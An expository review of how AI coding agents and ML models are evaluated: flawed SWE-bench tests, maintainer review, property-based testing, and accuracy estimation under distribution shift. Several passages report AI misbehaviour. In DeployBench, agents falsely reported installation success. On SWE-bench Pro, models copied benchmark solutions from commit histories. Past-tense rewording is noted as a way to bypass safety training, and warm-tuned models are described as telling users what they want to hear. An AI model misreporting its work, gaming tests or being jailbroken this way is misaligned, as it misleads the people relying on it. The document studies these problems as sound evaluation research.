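The best-known of these benchmarks, SWE-bench, came out in 2023. Its tasks are problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub and that developers have since fixed. The agent receives the text of the report, called an issue, and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It must write a patch, a set of changes to that code. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen:

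- Some tests fail on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the issue.
- Regression tests pass both before and after the developers' own fix. They check that the patch has not broken anything else.

The agent solves the task only if every test passes. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and published the 500 that passed review as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best models solved about 81% of them.

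### Patches that maintainers would not merge

A developer who wants to change an open-source project submits a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews it and either merges the change or asks for more work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared this kind of judgement with test results.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis. The issues had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's researchers read 15 of the patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none was fit to merge.

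| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

One of the four passing patches had a fault in its core function that the tests missed. METR estimated that the passing patches would take 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the time the original work took. But the sample is small. Even if half of all passing patches were fit to merge, a set of four would contain none about one time in 16. The reviewers were also not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

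The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is much stronger. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches by GPT-5 and four versions of Claude. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, and asked them to overlook missing tests because the agents had no instructions to write any.

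Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

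The size of the gap depends on the human baseline. Without adjusting for that baseline, the gap is 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues and wrote an acceptable patch for about 23%. Because the maintainers judged only 47 human patches, the true human acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that range and 30 at the high end, so its size is uncertain, but it is hard to dismiss as noise.

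Some of the rejected patches did not resolve the issue or broke other parts of the project. Others worked, but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The share of acceptable patches hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but on many issues the patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Test scores alone would have made this look like a large gain in acceptable patches. GPT-5 wrote clearly worse code than the Claude models by the maintainers' standards.

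Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would revise a patch after review. METR does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and expects better instructions to remove many of the objections. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so current models may do better. METR also found that test scores were rising faster than acceptance rates, but this result is weak, since it is not statistically significant without GPT-5.

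### Tests that reject correct patches

In February 2026, OpenAI reported the opposite error. It audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of the tasks, the tests require a detail that a correct patch doesn't need. One task asks the agent to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, the name that the original developer chose, so a working patch that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for behaviour that the description omits. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one missing root of an equation, but its tests come from a pull request that also fixed two other issues.

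A model can still pass such tests if it saw the original fix in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recite details of some fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A pass on one of these tasks may therefore reflect memory more than skill. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

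METR's study found a lower rate of unfair tests than this audit, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue (about 4%) on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the full 500, and it found them by auditing tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely.

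OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and human engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). A separate audit by one developer, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

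The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. It may have passed them by guessing an unstated detail or remembering the fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every change to the code.

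Some of the tests also let incomplete fixes pass. The agents found this to be the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers found it in 9.4%. These figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failures, and a wrong patch that passes leaves no such record.

A suite can therefore be too strict and too lax at the same time. Suppose an agent submits 100 patches, half of them correct:

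| | Tests pass | Tests fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch correct | 40 | 10 (too strict) | 50 |
| Patch wrong | 12 (too lax) | 38 | 50 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The score of 52% is close to the true rate of 50%, but the suite gives the wrong result for 22 patches. If the benchmark's owners corrected only the strict tests, the score would rise to 62% and become a worse estimate of the agent's ability.

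### A function that passes its examples

Property-based tests can help with both errors, because they try many inputs and do not prescribe how the code must produce its output. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, illustrate this with a faulty sorting function, which can be written out as follows:

```
def qsort(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    p = xs[0]
    smaller = [x for x in xs[1:] if x < p]
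    larger = [x for x in xs[1:] if x > p]
    return qsort(smaller) + [p] + qsort(larger)
```

The function takes the first number, p, sorts the smaller and larger numbers separately, and puts p between them. It passes three reasonable example tests: an empty list stays empty, [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3], and [5, −2, 9, 0] becomes [−2, 0, 5, 9]. A property-based test in Hypothesis, with its imports left out, could look like this:

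```
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_qsort(xs):
    ys = qsort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

The first assertion requires the output to be sorted. The second requires it to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A list with a repeated number fails the second assertion, because the function drops any later number equal to p. Hypothesis can shrink such a list to [0, 0], for which the function returns [0].

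The test needs both assertions. The faulty function always returns an ordered list, so a test with only the first assertion would pass on every input. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about order-only tests in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. Every correct sorting function has this property, but it is too weak to catch this fault.

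Tests can also miss the fault because of how the generator chooses inputs. If it draws ten integers uniformly from 1 to 1,000,000, only about one list in 22,000 contains a repeat, so 100 tests would almost certainly miss the fault. Nearly every list contains a repeat if the 10 integers are drawn from 0 to 9 instead.

Property-based tests would not remove all the problems in SWE-bench. A test that imports `get_annotation` fails any patch that gives the function a different name, however many inputs it checks. Checking properties of a function's output also cannot show whether its documentation is complete or whether another developer could maintain it.

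### Language models that write the tests

Choosing good properties takes time and knowledge of the code, so researchers have used language models to do it. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that reads a Python module and its documentation, proposes properties that the code is meant to have, and writes Hypothesis tests for them. The agent examines each failure and revises the test if the failure looks like a false alarm, or writes a bug report if it doesn't.

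The agent produced 984 reports on 933 modules from 100 packages. Two of the researchers judged a sample of 50 and concluded that 56% described real bugs and 32% described bugs worth reporting to the maintainers. These judgements are uncertain because the two reviewers' initial agreement was low (a kappa of 0.31, where 0 means no better than chance). When Claude graded all the reports, 18 of the 21 with the highest score were real, so ranking the reports can save a developer much of the checking.

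The team reported five bugs, and maintainers merged patches for three. In one, NumPy sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that allows only positive ones. A fourth report said that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. Its maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar. The agent had tested a reasonable property, but one that the function was not designed to satisfy.

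Maaz and colleagues estimate a cost of $9.93 per real bug, based on a cost of $5.56 per report and the 56% of sampled reports that were real bugs. But the sample came from the 80% of reports that Claude had graded highest. If none of the other 20% were real, about 45% of all reports would be real, and each real bug would cost about $12.40.

Reviewing the agent's reports cannot show how many bugs it missed. To measure that, Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries that the libraries' own tests did not catch. A model then read the documentation and wrote tests. The researchers counted a bug as found if one of the model's tests failed on the faulty library and passed after they repaired only that bug.

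When told to write property-based tests, the models found between 42.1% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 83.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, but it found 39.3% when given an open-ended request for a failing test, because it usually stopped after exposing one bug. Nearly all of the improvement came from telling it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation. Adding a list of useful kinds of property made almost no difference. Grok 4.1 Fast found more bugs (50.1%) without the instructions to write property-based tests.

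In a sample of the missed bugs, the most common faults were in the test inputs. In 31% of cases, the model had told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug, which is like testing the sorting function only on lists without repeats. In another 31%, the generator's range of values did not include the triggering inputs.

Naziri and colleagues extended testing beyond Python libraries to ten programs, including the database PostgreSQL, the compiler GCC and the machine-learning library PyTorch. Many of these take whole queries or programs as input, which are harder to generate than lists of numbers. The team ran the agent that Maaz and colleagues had designed on newer models and filed 180 bug reports from its tests. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65, fixed 23 and rejected three.

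Half of the 136 reports were still waiting for a reply, so the three rejections do not show that false alarms are rare. The confirmed bugs are better evidence, and they came from all ten programs. Most of the bugs were wrong results, which a tool that looks only for crashes would miss. The specialised tools were better at finding crashes, though. On the compilers, one called MetaMut found 23 and the agent found four, with none in common. Naziri and colleagues suggest having a specialised tool generate the inputs and a language model supply the properties.

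### Agents that stop before the installation works

The tests that agents write to decide whether their own work is finished can also be too lax. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a research paper, its code and a new virtual machine, and asked them to install everything the code needs. The 51 tasks came from machine learning, computer systems and other sciences. A hidden program then ran a small version of an experiment from the paper, such as training a model for a few steps, and checked the output.

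The best of five models, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 51.0% of tasks, and the weakest, GPT-5.4-Mini, on 7.8%. Of the 181 failures, 102 happened because the agent stopped by itself before reaching its limit on time or steps. In 60 of those cases, it reported success.

In one of them, GPT-5.3-Codex had to install AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models. It installed the method's own library, tested it on a toy model and reported success. The hidden program, which fine-tunes a real language model as in the paper, crashed because a package was missing. The toy model did not need that package, so the agent's test had passed.

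Wang and colleagues may have contributed to this by telling the agents to "run a simple test", which is what the AdaLoRA agent did. All the agents also used the same control software, OpenHands, and other software might produce fewer early stops. But the hidden program was not a demanding test, since it ran only a short version of each experiment and the researchers' own installation passed on all 51 tasks.

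A weak check can produce false passes in a benchmark as well as in an agent's own testing. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites the SetupX study, in which 90% of 100 Python projects passed a check that looked for missing packages without running any code. When the researchers imported the packages, only 38% passed.

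## Estimating accuracy in use from few labels or none

The most direct way to find out how often a model fails in use is to check its answers on a random sample of the inputs it receives. These inputs are usually easy to collect, because the model receives them anyway, but getting the right answers can be expensive. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that wants to use a network trained abroad to tell malignant from benign MRI scans. The hospital can easily collect scans of its own patients, but labelling them may require laboratory tests and even biopsies.

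The goal of testing is then to estimate the failure rate over the operational profile as precisely as possible with a fixed number of labels.

### Choosing which inputs to label

Suppose a model is confident about 90% of the inputs it receives in use and gets 1% of those wrong. It is unsure about the other 10% and gets 30% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. The testers don't know these error rates, but they can see the model's confidence on every input without labels.

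If they label 200 inputs at random, the standard error of their estimate (roughly its typical distance from the truth) is

√(0.039 × 0.961 / 200) ≈ 1.37 percentage points.

They can do better by sampling the two groups separately. A rule called Neyman allocation gives each group a number of labels proportional to its share of the inputs times the standard deviation of its errors. Here that is 0.9 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.090 for the confident group and 0.1 × √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.046 for the unsure one, which splits the 200 labels about 132 to 68. The testers then calculate

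error rate = 0.9 × (error rate among the 132) + 0.1 × (error rate among the 68).

The standard error falls to about 0.96 points, and random sampling would need about 409 labels to match it. The testers need the weights because the model will get about 22 of the 200 labelled inputs wrong, and without the weights they would report an error rate of 11%.

This works only if the model's confidence predicts its errors reasonably well. If both groups had an error rate of 3.9%, the same split would give a standard error of 1.53 points, which is higher than random sampling would give.

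Li and colleagues' experiments show that sampling by a model's confidence can estimate accuracy much less precisely than random sampling when the model is confidently wrong. They sorted images of handwritten digits by the model's confidence and took 20% of their labels from the most confident 80% of images, 40% from the next 10% and 40% from the least confident 10%. For three networks trained on correct labels, the variance of the accuracy estimate (the square of its standard error) was 20–38% of the variance under random sampling. They then trained three networks on data in which two digits, such as 8 and 0, had swapped labels, so that the networks misread those digits confidently. For these networks, the variance was 2.9 to 3.8 times as high as under random sampling.

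Most of this comes from the allocation. If errors are equally common at every level of confidence, the variance is 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25 times that of random sampling. If a hospital tests a model because it doubts the model suits its patients, it has the same reason to doubt the model's confidence.

### Sampling by the network's internal features

Li and colleagues therefore proposed cross-entropy sampling, which uses the last hidden layer of the network instead. The network computes its answer from the outputs of this layer's neurons, and they can remain informative even when the final answer is wrong. The method divides each neuron's range of outputs into 20 bands and looks for a small sample whose spread over the bands resembles that of all the field data. It works as follows:

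1. It selects 30 field inputs at random.
2. It draws 300 random groups of five more inputs and adds the group that brings the sample closest to the field data.
3. It repeats the second step until the sample reaches the number of labels that the testers can afford.

The measure of closeness is the average cross-entropy over the m neurons,

−(1/m) Σᵢ Σₖ Pᵢ(k) log Qᵢ(k),

where Pᵢ(k) is the share of field inputs for which neuron i's output falls in band k, and Qᵢ(k) is the same share in the sample. The estimated accuracy is simply the share of sampled inputs that the network gets right.

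The team ran 20 experiments on digits, steering angles and ImageNet photographs, some with swapped labels, blocked camera views or low-resolution images. Most experiments used samples of 35 to 180 labels. The method's variance was 37.5% to 70.8% of random sampling's, so it typically needed about half as many labels for the same precision. On ImageNet, 180 labels gave a standard error of just over two percentage points, compared with just over three for random sampling.

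Unlike random sampling, this method can give a biased estimate. The plain average is unbiased only if the sample represents the field data well in every respect that affects accuracy, and matching one neuron at a time does not guarantee that.

### Unequal sampling and failures found

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compared eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers and two steering networks. Some of the methods choose doubtful inputs more often and correct for this afterwards. If the testers draw n inputs from a field set of N, and πᵢ is the probability of choosing input i on any draw, the estimated failure rate is

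(1 / nN) Σ zᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the drawn inputs and zᵢ is 1 if the model gets input i wrong and 0 otherwise. An input with twice the chance of selection counts half as much, so the estimate is right on average however the testers set the probabilities, as long as every input that could fail has some chance of selection.

The results for 200 labels on handwritten digits, with the model's confidence guiding the methods that need a guide, were:

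| Method | Errors found | Precision compared with random sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 14.6 | – |
| Cross-entropy sampling | 15.6 | Similar |
| Separate samples by confidence | 38.4 | Similar |
| Probability proportional to doubt | 69.8 | Similar |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | Worse |

DeepEST, an earlier method from the same team, favours suspicious inputs once it has selected one. It found the most errors here, but its estimates varied more. The other methods exposed more errors than random sampling, which developers can use for retraining, but were hardly more precise. Random sampling's standard error for these three networks is about 1.6 to 2.1 points.

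On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, random sampling gave significantly more precise estimates than choosing inputs in proportion to the model's doubt (1 minus its confidence). One likely reason is that a confident mistake gets a very large weight. Suppose there are 10,000 field inputs and the average doubt is 0.05. An input with 99.9% confidence then has a selection probability of 0.001/500, or two in a million. If it appears among 200 draws and the model is wrong, that error adds 1 / (200 × 10,000 × 0.000002) = 25 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

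These experiments also support cross-entropy sampling less strongly than Li and colleagues' did. For one CIFAR-100 model, its error was larger with 800 labels than with 50. Guerriero and colleagues write that it was never among the three most precise methods, although their own rankings place it first for the steering networks. A tester therefore cannot count on it to halve the number of labels needed. Random sampling was often among the best three, and it needs no assumptions about the model.

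### Searching for failures that will occur

Many testing tools for neural networks search for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. Finding many of them is little evidence of how reliable the network is if users will never supply such inputs. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites an IBM study of traditional software in which about a third of the bugs would have taken 5,000 years of normal use to appear.

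The paper defines an operational adversarial example as one with a relatively high chance of occurring in use. This is stricter than requiring the input to look realistic, since a photograph of a horse in a lift is realistic but very rare. The paper proposes finding these examples by estimating the operational profile, selecting starting inputs that are both common and likely to be near a failure, and searching around each one for natural-looking changes that cause errors. Developers would then retrain the network, measure its reliability, and repeat the search if the reliability was still too low. The paper is a research plan and reports no experiments.

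The measuring step comes from the same group's reliability model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each: the probability Opᵢ that an input in use falls in cell i, and the probability λᵢ that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The overall failure rate is

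λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

The method applies the operational-profile formula to cells instead of single inputs. To estimate λᵢ, it generates random inputs inside the cell and counts the network's mistakes. It makes each cell smaller than the shortest distance between two labelled examples of different classes, and assumes that all inputs in a cell then have the same correct label. One labelled example therefore provides the test oracle for its whole cell.

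Zhao and colleagues' main example has only two input dimensions, a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. The method estimates a failure rate of 0.49%, although the network's error on the test set is 1.8%. They attribute the low estimate to the network's robustness. But the method assumes that the data come from the operational profile, in which case the test error is already a fair estimate of the failure rate. The more likely explanation is how the method treats cells with no labelled example. It takes the network's most common answer in such a cell as correct, so it counts no failures in a cell where the network is always wrong.

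The published upper bound, 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, also looks too low. It fits the paper's formula only if the figure listed as the variance is really a standard deviation. If that figure is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%.

The approach becomes much harder with real images. Dividing the range of each of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit into ten bands would give 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. Zhao and colleagues instead compressed the digits to eight dimensions and CIFAR-10 photographs to 16, and tested only the most common cells. This still took roughly 20 hours for the digits (170,000 cells at 0.43 seconds each) and 43 hours for the photographs (23,000 cells at 6.74 seconds each). The estimated failure rates were 3.7% for digits and 23.4% for photographs, compared with test errors of 2.4% and 8.5%. Neither dataset comes with a real operational profile, so it is unclear which figures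 are closer to the failure rates in use. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers often collect equal numbers of examples from every class, and that the mix in use may be unknown or may change.

### A bound for a changed profile

Nuclear engineers have a method for cases where the mix of inputs in use differs from the mix they tested. A protection system must shut down a reactor when something goes wrong, and engineers test it with several kinds of simulated emergency. At Sizewell B, a British power station, they ran 5,000 simulations to support a claim of no more than one failure per 1,000 emergencies. But the mix of emergencies in the tests may not match the mix that eventually occurs.

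*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) works out the worst case. If a system has an unknown probability qᵢ of failing each test of kind i, the chance that it passes all nᵢ tests of every kind is at most e^(−Σ nᵢqᵢ). If it does pass them all, the testers can rule out, at a confidence level of 1 − α, any set of failure probabilities for which Σ nᵢqᵢ exceeds ln(1/α), which is about 3 at 95% confidence.

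If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of the emergencies in use, the overall failure rate is Σ pᵢqᵢ. The worst case concentrates all the remaining doubt on the kind that is most common in use relative to how often the engineers tested it. This gives the bound

failure rate ≤ max(pᵢ / nᵢ) × ln(1/α).

When the tests match the operational profile, this bound is 3/n, where n is the number of tests without a failure. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 tests without a failure cover five kinds of emergency, but only six of the tests (0.2%) are of the rarest kind. If emergencies occur in use in the same proportions as in the tests, the failure rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. If the rarest kind instead makes up 10.2% of emergencies in use, the bound is 51 times higher, about 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, so the simple formula gives a somewhat higher bound than necessary.

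Adding a few well-chosen tests helps a great deal. If any one kind might be up to ten percentage points more common than expected, adding 300 tests of the rarest kind keeps the bound from growing by more than a factor of 2.3. Adding 300 tests of every kind keeps the bound at its original value, but increases the total number of tests by 50%.

Developers of learned models can use the same reasoning to decide which rare conditions need more tests. The formula requires a run without failures, however, so it is better suited to serious errors that should almost never happen than to ordinary misclassification. It also assumes that the failure rate within each kind of input stays the same. If the operator replaces the camera, for example, earlier tests on night-time images may no longer apply.

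### Accuracy without labels

When nobody can label the new inputs, testers can still estimate accuracy from the model's outputs. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, but networks tend to be overconfident, and this can get worse on unfamiliar data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes this problem in radar, where a change in the returning echoes can make a detector give wrong outputs with high confidence.

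*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which does not need the confidence values to be accurate probabilities. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 labelled images from the original source. ATC finds the confidence level that exactly 100 of these images fall below, say 0.7. If 18% of the unlabelled images from a new hospital fall below 0.7, ATC estimates an accuracy of 82% there. Garg and colleagues report that ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on image and language datasets, including WILDS.

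Another approach uses the agreement between models, which can be measured without labels. On many shifts, as described earlier, the accuracies of different models on old and new data lie close to a line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* found that where this holds for neural networks, the rates at which pairs of them agree lie on almost the same line. Suppose pairs of models that agreed on 95% of the old images agree on 88% of the new ones, and pairs that agreed on 90% now agree on 80%. A model with 90% accuracy on the old images should then have about 80% on the new ones. But if the models all make the same new mistake, they will still agree and the estimate will be too high.

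### Why no label-free method always works

Garg and colleagues prove that without assumptions about the shift or the model, no method can estimate accuracy correctly in every case, because the same unlabelled data can be consistent with different true accuracies.

Take an invented clinic where half the patients have influenza. Fever occurs in 90% of those who have it and 30% of those who don't, and a model diagnoses influenza whenever a patient has a fever. The model's accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%, and 60% of patients have a fever. A few months later, only 36% do. There are at least two possible explanations:

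- Covariate shift: fewer patients have a fever, but a fever means the same as before. In the original data, the model was right about 75% of patients with a fever and 87.5% of those without. Its accuracy is now 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%.
- Label shift: influenza has become rarer, but its symptoms are the same. A fever rate of 36% means that 10% of patients have influenza, because 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%. The model's accuracy is now 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%.

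The model's only input is whether a patient has a fever, so its outputs and confidence are identical in both cases. Any method that uses only the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data must produce the same accuracy estimate for both, and that estimate will be wrong in at least one. If the symptoms of influenza have also changed, the accuracy could differ from that in either case.

Reweighting the old labelled data to match the new inputs gives an accuracy estimate of 83%, because it assumes covariate shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods for estimating performance make this assumption, and studies what happens when the population changes and faulty data appear at the same time. Someone who knows the clinic may be able to judge which explanation is more plausible, but nobody can tell which is correct from the unlabelled records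 alone.

### Recent comparisons

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods across 197 shifts in two sets of small photographs and one set of skin-lesion images. On average, ATC's estimates of accuracy were off by 4.4 percentage points. Estimates from temperature scaling, which rescales the model's confidence to match its accuracy on old data, were off by 7.3 points.

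These methods adjust every class in the same way, but models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Adjusting each class separately reduced ATC's average error to 3.5 points. In a separate comparison, the team's combination of three methods had an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. The team chose a different combination for each task and measure, which favours its method if the choice relied on the test results.

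An average error of three points may be small enough to notice a large drop, but some errors were much larger. When the new photographs came only from the two rarest classes, the existing methods were off by 27.0 points on average, and adjusting by class reduced this only to 21.7. Even the team's combined method missed the true sensitivity by 15.8 points on average, a serious problem for a skin-cancer test. Most of the shifts were also artificial, with 190 made by altering the photographs and only seven, all in the skin-lesion data, coming from real changes of institution.

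Two other papers use evidence beyond the model's own outputs. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that relying only on the model under test is risky because the shift also distorts its predictions, and adds guidance from a large general-purpose model. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a separate evaluator on past shifts with known accuracy, then adapts it with a few labelled datasets. Garg and colleagues objected to earlier methods of this kind because a relation learned from past shifts can fail on a new one, and their objection may still apply.

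### Combining predictions with a few labels

Even a small random sample of labels can correct a bad estimate. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a model's predictions on a large unlabelled set and measures their error on a small labelled one. If g(x) is the predicted probability that the model is wrong on input x, and z is 1 when it is wrong and 0 otherwise, then

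error rate = average of g(x) over the unlabelled inputs + average of z − g(x) over the labelled ones.

Suppose the model's confidence implies an error rate of 2.0% on 100,000 unlabelled inputs. On 200 labelled inputs, the confidence implies 2.1%, but the model gets nine (4.5%) wrong. The corrected estimate is 2.0% + (4.5% − 2.1%) = 4.4%. The correction works under any kind of shift if the labelled inputs are a random sample from the new setting.

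Better predictions make the estimate more precise. In the example at the start of this section, accurate predictions of 1% and 30% would reduce the standard error with 200 random labels from 1.37 to about 1.22 points. Choosing the inputs by confidence reduced it further, to 0.96. Useless predictions add no precision, but the estimate remains unbiased.

### Drift alarms

A drift alarm compares recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones and alerts staff when the difference is too large to be chance. A change need not mean the model has become worse, as with the surge in sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived. In the invented clinic, the fall in fevers from 60% to 36% would set off the alarm whether accuracy had risen to 83% or fallen to 72%. If the fever rate stayed at 60% but a new illness caused many of the fevers, the model would get worse without setting off the alarm.

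The amount of data also affects what an alarm can detect. With 100 patients, the standard error of the fever rate is about five points, so a fall from 60% to 52% could easily be due to chance. With a million patients, even a fall to 59.8% is about four standard errors, though such a small change would hardly affect the model's accuracy. A clinic could use the alarm to decide when to label a new random sample. About 200 diagnoses would normally be enough to tell 72% from 83%.

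## Replaying real conversations before a model is released

A random sample of labels shows how well a model handles the inputs it already receives in use. A new language model has no such inputs yet, so developers rely on tests when deciding whether to release it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and behaviour in use. OpenAI has tried to narrow this gap by having each new model reply to conversations that users had with the previous one.

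### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. First, many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. A model can sometimes use a shortcut to pick the right option in a multiple-choice question, for example. Second, good benchmark scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use. Third, testers can't foresee every kind of failure. Rewriting a harmful request in the past tense, for instance, can be enough to get round a model's safety training.

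The second reason rests partly on a study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They fine-tuned five language models to sound warmer. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics. But on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. Bengio and colleagues give the increase as 10 to 30 points, the range in the study's abstract, and infer that some harms appear only in deployment. The study shows that the standard benchmarks were the wrong tests for this problem, but it doesn't quite support that inference, because the team found the errors with sets of test questions.

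The study also found that what users say about themselves affects the errors. When users expressed sadness with a question, the gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 for the bare question. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief. Test sets of bare questions leave out such remarks, which occur in real conversations. The journal Nature has since published the study, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026).

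Bengio and colleagues also cite *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, a study of an AI agent that talks to patients by phone, which they say covers more than 300,000 real interactions. The agent's rate of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in its first version to 99.4% in its fourth. But it is unclear whether the callers were patients. The chief executive of the developer, Hippocratic AI, has called the interactions "test calls" and said the company hired clinicians to test the product, while the company's *Clinical Research* page describes them as real patient calls. If they were test calls, the study is an example of thorough testing, not of failures that appeared in use.

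### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method, which has five steps:

1. The team draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
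3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the team's list.
4. For each kind on the list, another language model acts as a grader and flags the replies that show it. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, the same graders check a sample of its real replies, and the team compares the two rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a holiday budget and then asked it to add the flights. The replay keeps both requests and GPT-5.2's first answer, and GPT-5.4 writes the second.

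Because the sample is random, it follows the previous model's operational profile, so the forecast estimates how often a behaviour will occur in use.

The experiments used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and the rest with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and all API traffic, so the measured rates don't describe those uses.

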